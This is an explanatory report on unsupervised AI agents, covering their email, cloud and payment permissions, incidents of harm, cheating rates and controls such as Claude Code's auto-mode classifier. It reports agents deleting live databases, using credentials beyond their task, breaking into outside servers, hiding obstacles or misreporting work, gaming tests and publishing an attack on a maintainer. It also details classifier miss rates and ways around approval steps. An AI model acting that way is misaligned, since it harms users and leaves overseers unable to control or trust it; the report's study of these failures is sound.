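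Agents' access to email has changed quickly. In May, Google opened its connectors for Gmail and its other office products to developers in a public preview (Google, 2026). When the software vendor Drag checked the Gmail connector in July for its guide *Gmail MCP Server*, it found that an agent could write a draft but not send it. The newer instructions in Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* list tools to send, reply to and forward messages and move them to the trash. An agent can also create a filter, a rule for sorting incoming mail that stays in force after the run ends.

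Moving an email to the trash is easy to reverse, but sending one usually isn't. Gmail's "Undo" button works for five seconds by default and 30 seconds at most, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. Microsoft says Outlook can recall a message only if the recipient belongs to the same organisation and hasn't opened it. Neither feature helps much if an agent emails a customer overnight.

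Google therefore built an approval step into the connector. Before an agent sends an email, Google's server has the agent's program show the user an approval form and waits for the answer. For programs that can't show forms, Google provides a separate version of the connector without the tools that normally need approval. An administrator can block an action even if the user would approve it. The approval step also applies to service accounts that act for users, so running an agent in the background doesn't avoid it.

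This control is much stronger than the one Slack's documentation describes, but it only covers email sent through Google's connector. An agent with a key for a mail-sending service such as Resend can bypass Google's form and send email with a few lines of code.

### Cloud accounts

To put a program online, a person used to have to open a hosting account, enter card details and copy a key into the project. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and applications, announced in April that agents could now create an account for their users, start a paid subscription, register a web address and receive a token for putting code online.

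Cloudflare designed the system with the payment company Stripe, and it runs through a command-line program called Stripe Projects. Stripe says the program works with more than 60 providers of databases, hosting, email and other services. One command connects the user's existing account with a provider, or opens a new one, and sets up the service. The program then saves the service's key in a file on the user's computer. Companies can use the system today, but Stripe labels it a developer preview and warns that commands may change.

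The user must first sign in to Stripe and, for paid plans, add a payment method. After that, an agent can run the commands with settings that skip the usual prompts. One setting automatically confirms actions, including removing a service, and another accepts the provider's terms of service. The user may therefore be approving purchases during setup, before anyone knows what the agent will buy.

Removing an unwanted service takes one command, but if the service is a database, its data could be lost unless the provider has kept a backup. The service's old keys also stay in the user's local files until somebody deletes or overwrites them.

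In Stripe Projects, agents start in a development environment, a separate set of services for testing. This default prevents accidents, but an agent that decides it needs the live database may be able to switch environments unless the company keeps those credentials out of its reach. Stripe's instructions include a command for switching, and agents use the same commands as people. Banna's claim in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that an agent that goes "off-script" won't affect the live product is therefore too strong.

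### How an agent pays with nobody present

In Stripe Projects, the agent never handles the card number. When it chooses a paid plan, Stripe creates a token that lets that one provider charge the user. The user can set a monthly limit, but it applies to each provider separately, so with a limit of $100 and three providers, the total can reach $300. Users who want a fixed overall budget have to divide it among the providers themselves. According to Prisma, which sells databases through the system, Stripe rejects an upgrade that costs more than the provider's limit and counts charges for extra usage towards it.

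Buying from an ordinary shop is harder, because the shop has to know that the agent is allowed to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to solve this with mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. An "open" mandate sets limits for a future purchase, and a "closed" mandate covers one exact basket and price. Worldline, a payment processor, gives the example of a user who wants a new pair of limited-edition sneakers on the day they come out, for less than €250. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would work like this:

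1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the limits to the user, who signs them. The mandates contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. On release day, the agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed record of the items and the price.
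4. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key. Each contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the shop's record, so the mandates don't fit a basket with a different price or different items.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against the user's limits. If the purchase fits, it gives the agent a payment credential.
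6. The shop checks the basket against its own record and the user's limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential is for this basket and takes the payment.
7. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts, which record whether they accepted or rejected the purchase.

Ordinary code has to make all these checks, even if the shop uses AI elsewhere. An agent that misreads a price therefore can't spend €400 under a €250 limit, but it can buy the wrong size if the user's limits don't mention size. The agent drafts those limits, so a user who signs without reading them closely may authorise more than they intended.

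AP2's rule against using one open mandate for several purchases also looks weak. The agent must not present such a mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but this relies on the agent to comply, and the same document treats the agent as a potential attacker. Presumably the companies checking the mandates would also have to watch for repeats.

Stripe's other approach is to give each agent its own payment card. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes virtual cards that a company can restrict to certain kinds of seller, to an amount per purchase or per month, or to a single use. When the agent tries to pay, Stripe sends the company's server the seller's name and the amount. By default, the server has two seconds to approve or decline the purchase before the card's preset rules apply. A person can't realistically review a purchase in that time, so the company has to program the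 rules for approving purchases in advance.

The card's limits cover the seller and the amount, but not the items. A card that allows $100 at an office supplier will also allow a $100 purchase of the wrong paper. With an AP2 mandate, the user can list acceptable items as well as shops, according to a guide to the protocol by Eco, a vendor.

Getting money back takes longer than spending it. A card payment usually becomes final one or two days after approval, and the final amount can differ from the approved one. In Stripe's example, a company approves $75, the seller charges $92, and the company disputes the extra $17. The company has 110 days to submit the dispute and may not win. Stripe suggests that agents could find and file such disputes automatically. AP2 does not set out how to settle disputes or give refunds. Its signed records can show what the user authorised. This would help a user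 in a dispute with a dishonest shop, but could count against a user whose agent bought something foolish within the authorised limits.

These schemes are at different stages. Stripe offers cards for agents, but companies have to apply for them. It also lets consumers' agents pay from its Link wallet. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the person must approve each request, and spending within a preset limit is planned but not yet available. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that the lenders Affirm and Klarna use Stripe's payment tokens. AP2 is a published specification whose first version covered only purchases with the user present. More than 60 firms backed its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, but this does not mean they process payments with it.

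### How much agents use these systems

Banna reports that agents send 70% of the requests for API resources made through Stripe's command-line program. That figure includes all kinds of requests, from looking up a customer record to starting a subscription, and doesn't show how many a person approved. Atlassian says that nearly 40% of its connector's monthly users are enterprise customers, but doesn't give the total number of users.

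None of these companies has published how many emails, purchases or cloud accounts agents handle without approval. Their documentation is good evidence of what agents can do but almost no evidence of their usual behavior.

### One ticket across four systems

The following example is invented but uses the kinds of access described above. A customer of a small company that lists holiday homes complains that searching the site is slow. A support worker creates a ticket, and an automated rule starts a coding agent. The agent has access to the ticketing system, Stripe Projects and a mail-sending service, and nobody is watching it. It decides to move the search to an outside provider.

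| What the agent does | Would a code review show it? | Can somebody undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the ticket and its comments | Sometimes | Nothing to undo |
| Opens an account with a search provider and accepts its terms | **No**, though the provider's name may appear in a project file | Yes, by closing the account |
| Starts a plan at $50 a month | **No** | It can be cancelled, but a refund depends on the provider |
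| Saves the provider's key on the computer | **No**, because the project leaves that file out of the repository | Yes, by replacing the key |
| Copies the company's listings to the provider | **No**, only the code for copying them | Only if the provider deletes its copy |
| Rewrites the search code and opens a pull request | Yes | Yes, by closing it or reverting the merge |
| Emails the customer that search is now fast | **No** | No |
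| Marks the ticket as done | **No**, but the ticket shows it | Yes |

What the reviewer sees depends partly on the product. When somebody assigns a Linear ticket to Copilot, the agent stores the ticket's description and comments in the pull request, according to GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Linear*. Stripe Projects keeps a list of the project's services in a file that belongs in the repository, so an attentive reviewer might notice the new provider there, but wouldn't see the email or the payment.

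The next morning, an engineer rejects the pull request because a small change to the company's own database would have made the search just as fast. This stops the code, but the company is still paying for the plan, the provider still has the listings, and the customer believes the problem is solved. To find this out, the engineer would have to check Stripe's spending report, the mail service's log and the ticket, or read the full record of the agent's run if the company kept it.

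A safer setup would give the agent no mail access during the coding task and leave the email to a separate automation that starts after the merge. Linear supports this but points out that a merge isn't a deployment. If the company doesn't deploy immediately, the customer could still hear about the fix before it reaches the site.

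## What has gone wrong when agents acted unsupervised?

Unsupervised agents have deleted live databases and tens of thousands of files, published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and sent police an invented tip about a murder. The tasks were mostly routine, and no attacker was involved. These failures have four main causes. An agent may take a step nobody asked for, misjudge what a command will affect, give a false or incomplete report of its work, or cheat so that an unfinished task looks finished. Many cases involve more than one cause.

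### Actions nobody asked for

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. The most common type of complaint is overeager action, where an agent tries to help with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of the reports as overeager.

The best-known case happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, the company's founder, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When the agent came across a credential that didn't match, it looked for another and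 found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live database, and deleting it took a single request and nine seconds.

The next morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the data was recovered two days after the deletion.

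Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and wrote that Railway had no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest of several levels, and that Crane could have chosen one limited to a single project. Both sides agree that the token could delete live data and that Railway's token-creation process didn't make this clear.

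They also disagree about the backups. Crane cited Railway's documentation, according to which deleting a volume also deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. Crane evidently didn't know this, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told PocketOS whether it could recover the data.

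Railway's website gave users 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules also told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, this was also a mistake about what the command would affect. But a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the record of the run, so it may not describe what actually led to the deletion.

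An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a similar cause, though the company disputes how much the agent was to blame. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

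Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second outage had involved AI.

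The two explanations are compatible. The engineer's permissions were broader than expected, which allowed the deletion, but Kiro chose to do it. As Amazon says, a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system to repair it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

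Overeager agents also work around restrictions. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several such cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes three of them. Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, found a security flaw in that code, and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, the same model queried a state agency's database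 without paying the required fee.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact and, as far as it knows, involved no customer data. It notified the agencies involved but didn't name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check how serious the cases were.

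An agent can cause harm without access to a company's systems. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request with a small change meant to speed up matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project wanted human contributors and had set aside that simple task for newcomers. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past contributions and published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice and insecurity.

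In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes being attacked in an agent's blog post. The agent needed only a GitHub account and a blog to do this. It later posted an apology, but many people had already read the attack. The main open question is whether a person was behind it. The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, but nobody has been able to confirm this. The operator also published the agent's personality file, which contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. If the operator's account is true, no person chose to attack Shambaugh, but a person had written instructions that made a hostile reply more likely.

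### Mistakes about what a command will affect

Agents can also do damage while carrying out a step that is part of the task. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the developer had asked for repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. Most of the jobs went well, but one involved rebuilding a testing environment that contained Windows junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them to the live project and deleted the files there.

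The agent deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone to stop it in time to save much. It also damaged the project's Git repository, so the files' history was lost. Programmers on Reddit criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

The evidence for this case is weak. It comes from a single Reddit post, which its writer has since deleted, and neither report says that anyone else examined the computer. But the mechanism is plausible because ordinary deletion scripts can make the same mistake with links. The case also shows a limit of having users approve each command. A user could have approved a reasonable-looking request to clear out an old test folder without knowing where the links led.

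During an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had the model invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page was about the murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote in the form that it might have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

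Anthropic believes the model was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. If so, it followed its instructions but treated a real police form as practice material. A person given the same instructions would almost certainly have known not to send the tip.

The tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and no investigator received it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police department's objection that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The department also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of that delay was in detection. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October according to the department, or on 8 October according to Anthropic's report. Anthropic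 has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

### False and incomplete reports

When nobody watches an agent work, its user depends heavily on the agent's own report of what it did. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without permission. The agent had write access to the live database and deleted it despite the freeze, along with records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

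The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state. A user who believed the agent might have given up on the data or started rebuilding it by hand. Lemkin also said that the agent had earlier filled a database with 4,000 invented people and misreported test results.

Lemkin's posts are the main source for these details, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones, and announced a mode that lets the agent plan and discuss a change without making it.

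Omissions in an agent's report are harder to notice than false statements. Suppose an agent has to add a sales chart to a company's website but can't find the file with the sales figures. It draws the chart with made-up numbers, the tests pass, and it reports that the chart is finished. Every statement in the report may be true, but the user doesn't learn that the numbers are made up.

OpenAI measured this kind of omission when it compared two new models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. But they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so a model can get better at staying within its limits while its reports get less complete. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions.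 Companies that run the same models in other software may need to add similar instructions.

An agent may also damage someone else's work and not report it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, where teams store the results of earlier builds. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The other team would have found out only when its next build failed or took far longer than usual.

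### Cheating on the task

An agent cheats when it finds a way to pass the check on its work without doing the work properly. For example, a coding agent that can't fix a bug might weaken the test that detects it. Researchers call this reward hacking because developers train models by rewarding results that pass automatic checks, so a model can earn the reward by cheating.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, provides the broadest recent measurements. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and counted the share of runs in which the agent cheated. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant ran five times. The rates for some of the newest models are below. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

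| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Results vary widely between models, even those from the same developer. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

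Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it can hide large differences between them. An agent would score 8.0% if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, or if it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a team whose work resembled one of those two scenarios would see much more cheating than the average suggests.

Gray Swan also uses a broad definition, which covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Deleting the cache file counts, even though it did free up space. Gray Swan's figures therefore include some overeager action, which makes them more useful for choosing an agent but less exact as a measure of cheating.

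The rates can be much higher on other tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges. In each challenge, an agent has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Under normal conditions, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, and only one model never cheated. Some models searched the web for published solutions, and others read the flag from the testing system's files. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly.

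Kouremetis also tested whether instructions could prevent cheating. One version told the models to solve the challenge legitimately and not search for the answer. The strictest listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still cheated under the strictest version, and the instructions increased cheating in four. Cheating also shifted from web searching towards probing the testing system. The instructions were worth giving, but a team that relied on them alone would still have had to check the results.

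Cheating can also harm outsiders. According to InternetUA, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

In everyday coding, agents may cheat more often than users' complaints suggest. Only 217 of the 3,607 reports in Reward Hacking in the Wild are labelled as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering, compared with 622 as destructive actions. But people notice a deleted database within hours, while they may not notice a weakened test until the bug it should have caught reaches users.

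### Why cases can't show how often agents fail

Nobody knows how many unsupervised runs end without trouble, so even a complete list of disasters would not give a failure rate. GitHub counted 110 million agent-started pull requests in September 2026. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That is tiny compared with the number of runs behind those pull requests, but it is probably an undercount, because companies have little reason to publicise their accidents and Cyera, which sells security software, can count only the cases it finds.

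News reporting also favours dramatic failures, such as a deleted company database, over small ones, such as an agent wasting an afternoon. Even among the complaints users posted in public, severe harm was rare. The classifier used by Reward Hacking in the Wild rated 40.7% of the incidents negligible and 38.1% minor, meaning that any loss was recoverable. It rated 17.1% significant and 3.4%, or 121 incidents, severe. These ratings are uncertain because they come from an AI model reading unverified posts.

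A few measurements include uneventful runs. After three Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of runs) for similar cases, as described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the three incidents and a fourth that Anthropic had discovered in August, but no others as serious.

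Most of the 481 million runs showed no sign of internet access and could hardly have harmed an outside system, so four in 481 million is a poor estimate of the risk in ordinary coding work. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, produced a much higher rate. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. This figure is also a poor estimate for ordinary coding work, because the task itself was to break into a system.

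*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company found, through monitoring, attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single output from the model, and a long run can contain hundreds, so the share of runs with an attempt can be higher. If each of 200 completions in a run had a 0.01% chance of an attempt, about 2% of runs would contain at least one.

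In a separate test of destructive behaviour in Claude Code, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's output. Mythos Preview then acted destructively 18 to 25% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, did so 40 to 48% of the time. The test is useful for comparing models, but it deliberately puts them in situations that agents may rarely meet in real work.

### Conditions that recur

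The cases are better evidence of how an ordinary mistake turns into a serious loss.

| Case | What the agent could reach | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Everything in the Railway account | Railway's recovery of the data |
| 48,000 files | The live project, through links in a test folder | Nothing reported |
| Replit | The live database | A rollback the agent had called impossible |
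| Kiro | A live AWS system, with an engineer's broad permissions | The outage affected one service in one region |
| matplotlib | A GitHub account and a public blog | Very little |
| Police tip | Forms on public websites | The police website's spam filter |

In several cases the agent had far more access than its task required. PocketOS's agent was working on a test system but could delete live data because a powerful token was stored in a file it could read. Crane had not deliberately given it that token. To know what an agent can do, a company therefore has to consider every credential the agent could find, as well as those it was given.

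The location of the copies mostly determined whether a deletion was permanent. The developer who lost 48,000 files kept the project's history on the same computer, where one faulty command could destroy both. At PocketOS, the backups the company knew about disappeared with the data, and its customers spent days without their records. A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent has no credentials to delete it and somebody knows that it exists and how to restore it.

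Written prohibitions also failed repeatedly. PocketOS's agent had rules against destructive commands, and Lemkin had told Replit's agent to change nothing. Kouremetis's experiment suggests that such instructions do prevent many violations, and news reports cover only the cases in which they failed. But where one violation can destroy a business's records, the agent also needs limits on its permissions that it can't ignore.

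These conditions may be just as common in runs that go well. Many developers probably keep powerful tokens in their project files without having an accident, so the cases can't show how much more likely a broad token makes a deletion. They do show that a broad token makes a deletion more damaging. If the PocketOS agent's token had been limited to the staging environment, the agent could have made the same decision and deleted only test data.

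## Which permissions and checks limit what an agent can do?

A team can tell an agent what not to do, have the agent's own software check each action, or set limits elsewhere, for example on the server that stores the code. Written instructions take almost no effort but fail most easily. Limits outside the agent's software still apply when the model makes a bad decision, but somebody has to set them up, and some make people wait or review more. Claude Code, the agent with the most public pull requests, now has a second AI model approve actions by default, instead of the user.

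### Written instructions

Developers usually put standing instructions in a file such as CLAUDE.md, which the harness sends to the model along with the task. As Anthropic explains in Claude Code's documentation, these instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the software allows.

Duncan Grazier is the only person working on Whelk, an application with a server and versions for phones and computers. In the project's first 108 days, its repository received 2,364 commits, of which 1,551 listed an AI model as co-author. *Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes two rules that each began as a sentence in a file. One told the agents not to write comments, the notes programmers use to explain code. Seven weeks later, the code had about 1,200 new comments.

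The other rule was that agents must never merge changes, but one did on 24 September. Four days later Grazier enforced the rule with a server permission, and the server now rejects any agent's attempt to merge. No agent merged anything between then and 17 November.

This is one developer's account and covers only seven weeks under the new permission, but the explanation is convincing. The server checks whether an account has permission to merge, while a model must weigh a written rule against everything else in its task. Grazier found that agents follow such rules until they have a good reason for an exception in the case at hand, and that each of the 1,200 comments was a small, defensible exception. Instructions still prevent some bad behaviour, as they did in Kouremetis's experiment on cheating.

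Grazier also requires a person to mark tasks as done, choose the next task and answer an agent's question when it needs a decision. Only a person or a timer can start a release. All the work therefore has to wait for Grazier, who keeps each change under 1,500 hand-written lines and handles one branch at a time. The project can grow only as fast as one person can read carefully, which Grazier considers the right limit for software that will hold people's private data.

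### Approval prompts and permission rules

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness prompts the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Users can reduce the number of prompts with permission rules. An allow rule lets a type of action run without a prompt, an ask rule always brings up a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the action. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so if a company denies all commands for its cloud account, a developer's rule allowing one of those commands has no effect.

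Permission prompts take users' attention and delay work. If an agent needs permission overnight, it stops until somebody responds. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts often make long background runs impossible, and that frustrated users turn off the restrictions, approve commands they don't fully understand, or write allow rules that are far too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) similarly reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that many of these rules allowed nearly anything.

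Claude Code has a stricter default for unattended automated jobs. They start in Manual mode, and the harness denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. This is safe, but a developer has to work out in advance which commands the job will need, and the job can fail if even one hasn't been allowed.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

An action classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action, is meant to avoid both the interruptions and the risk of running with no checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in unusual detail. When the agent wants to act, the following happens:

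1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, because such a rule would keep the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier.
2. Reading and searching files needs no further check. Neither do edits inside the project folder, since a developer can review and undo them with version control.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier's fast stage, including shell commands, web requests and calls to other software. The model answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
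4. If the fast stage flags the action, the slow stage looks at it again, and this time the model reasons through the case before it decides.

Anthropic has since added some exceptions. For example, changes to certain protected files always get a check, even inside the project folder.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the tool output because it may contain hostile text. In Anthropic's tests, including them made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But without them, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

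The classifier compares the action with a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. It should treat anything the user didn't request as unauthorised. In one example from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the deletion is permanent and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another rule covers an agent that hits an access error and starts searching for other credentials, which is how the deletion at PocketOS began.

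When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At launch, a run with no user to ask ended at this point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now carries on without running the blocked action, so someone who starts a job overnight can't count on repeated blocks to stop it.

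The classifier also slows the agent down, because each check adds a round trip to a model before the command can run. Anthropic stopped charging for these checks on its individual and Team plans in August, but separate classifier requests still count as usage on Enterprise plans and on accounts that pay by the token. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that the classifier may block routine work unless administrators list the repositories, storage and internal services that the company trusts.

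### How often auto mode is wrong

For the launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| What Anthropic measured | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
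| Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow stage makes auto mode bearable to use. An agent taking 500 harmless actions would set off about 42 false alarms with the fast stage alone and about two with both stages. After each of those two, it would usually need only one more attempt. But the slow stage also allows some dangerous actions that the fast stage correctly flagged.

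The 17% miss rate comes from very few cases. It corresponds to 9 misses out of 52, and a slightly different set of 52 actions could easily have produced 6 misses or 13. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a share *p* measured on *n* cases, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier might therefore miss one overeager action in eleven, or nearly one in three. The false alarm rate is much more precise because it rests on 10,000 actions, and the same formula gives 0.3% to 0.5%.

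The interval accounts only for chance, and there are other reasons to doubt the figure. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast stage, which may make the classifier look better than it would on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which the classifier treated as permission for a force push, a command that overwrites the history stored on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this with new instructions but found none that did more good than harm.

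Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how users would otherwise check the agent's actions. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every permission prompt carefully. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These figures describe the launch version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has added other protections. For example, when a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives a report of whether any exists. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks are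 more malicious than anything an agent would normally do, so the 7% can't replace the 17% as an estimate of how often the classifier misses overeager actions.

At launch, auto mode blocked an agent from pushing code directly to a repository's main branch. It now allows this in the repository the agent is working in. A team can block these pushes with a rule on the server or a deny rule in Claude Code. Telling the agent "don't push" also works, but unlike a deny rule, that instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens the record of a long session.

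### From an option to the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026. One reason it gave was a study in which auto mode stopped more dangerous commands than people did. In late October the company began extending auto mode to most Claude apps. By November it was the default on every plan and cloud provider in recent versions of Claude Code, whether used in a terminal or in the VS Code editor.

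Users who had chosen another default could keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. For most other users, a model now decides whether the agent may take an action, unless they change the setting.

### Sandboxes and Codex's Auto-review

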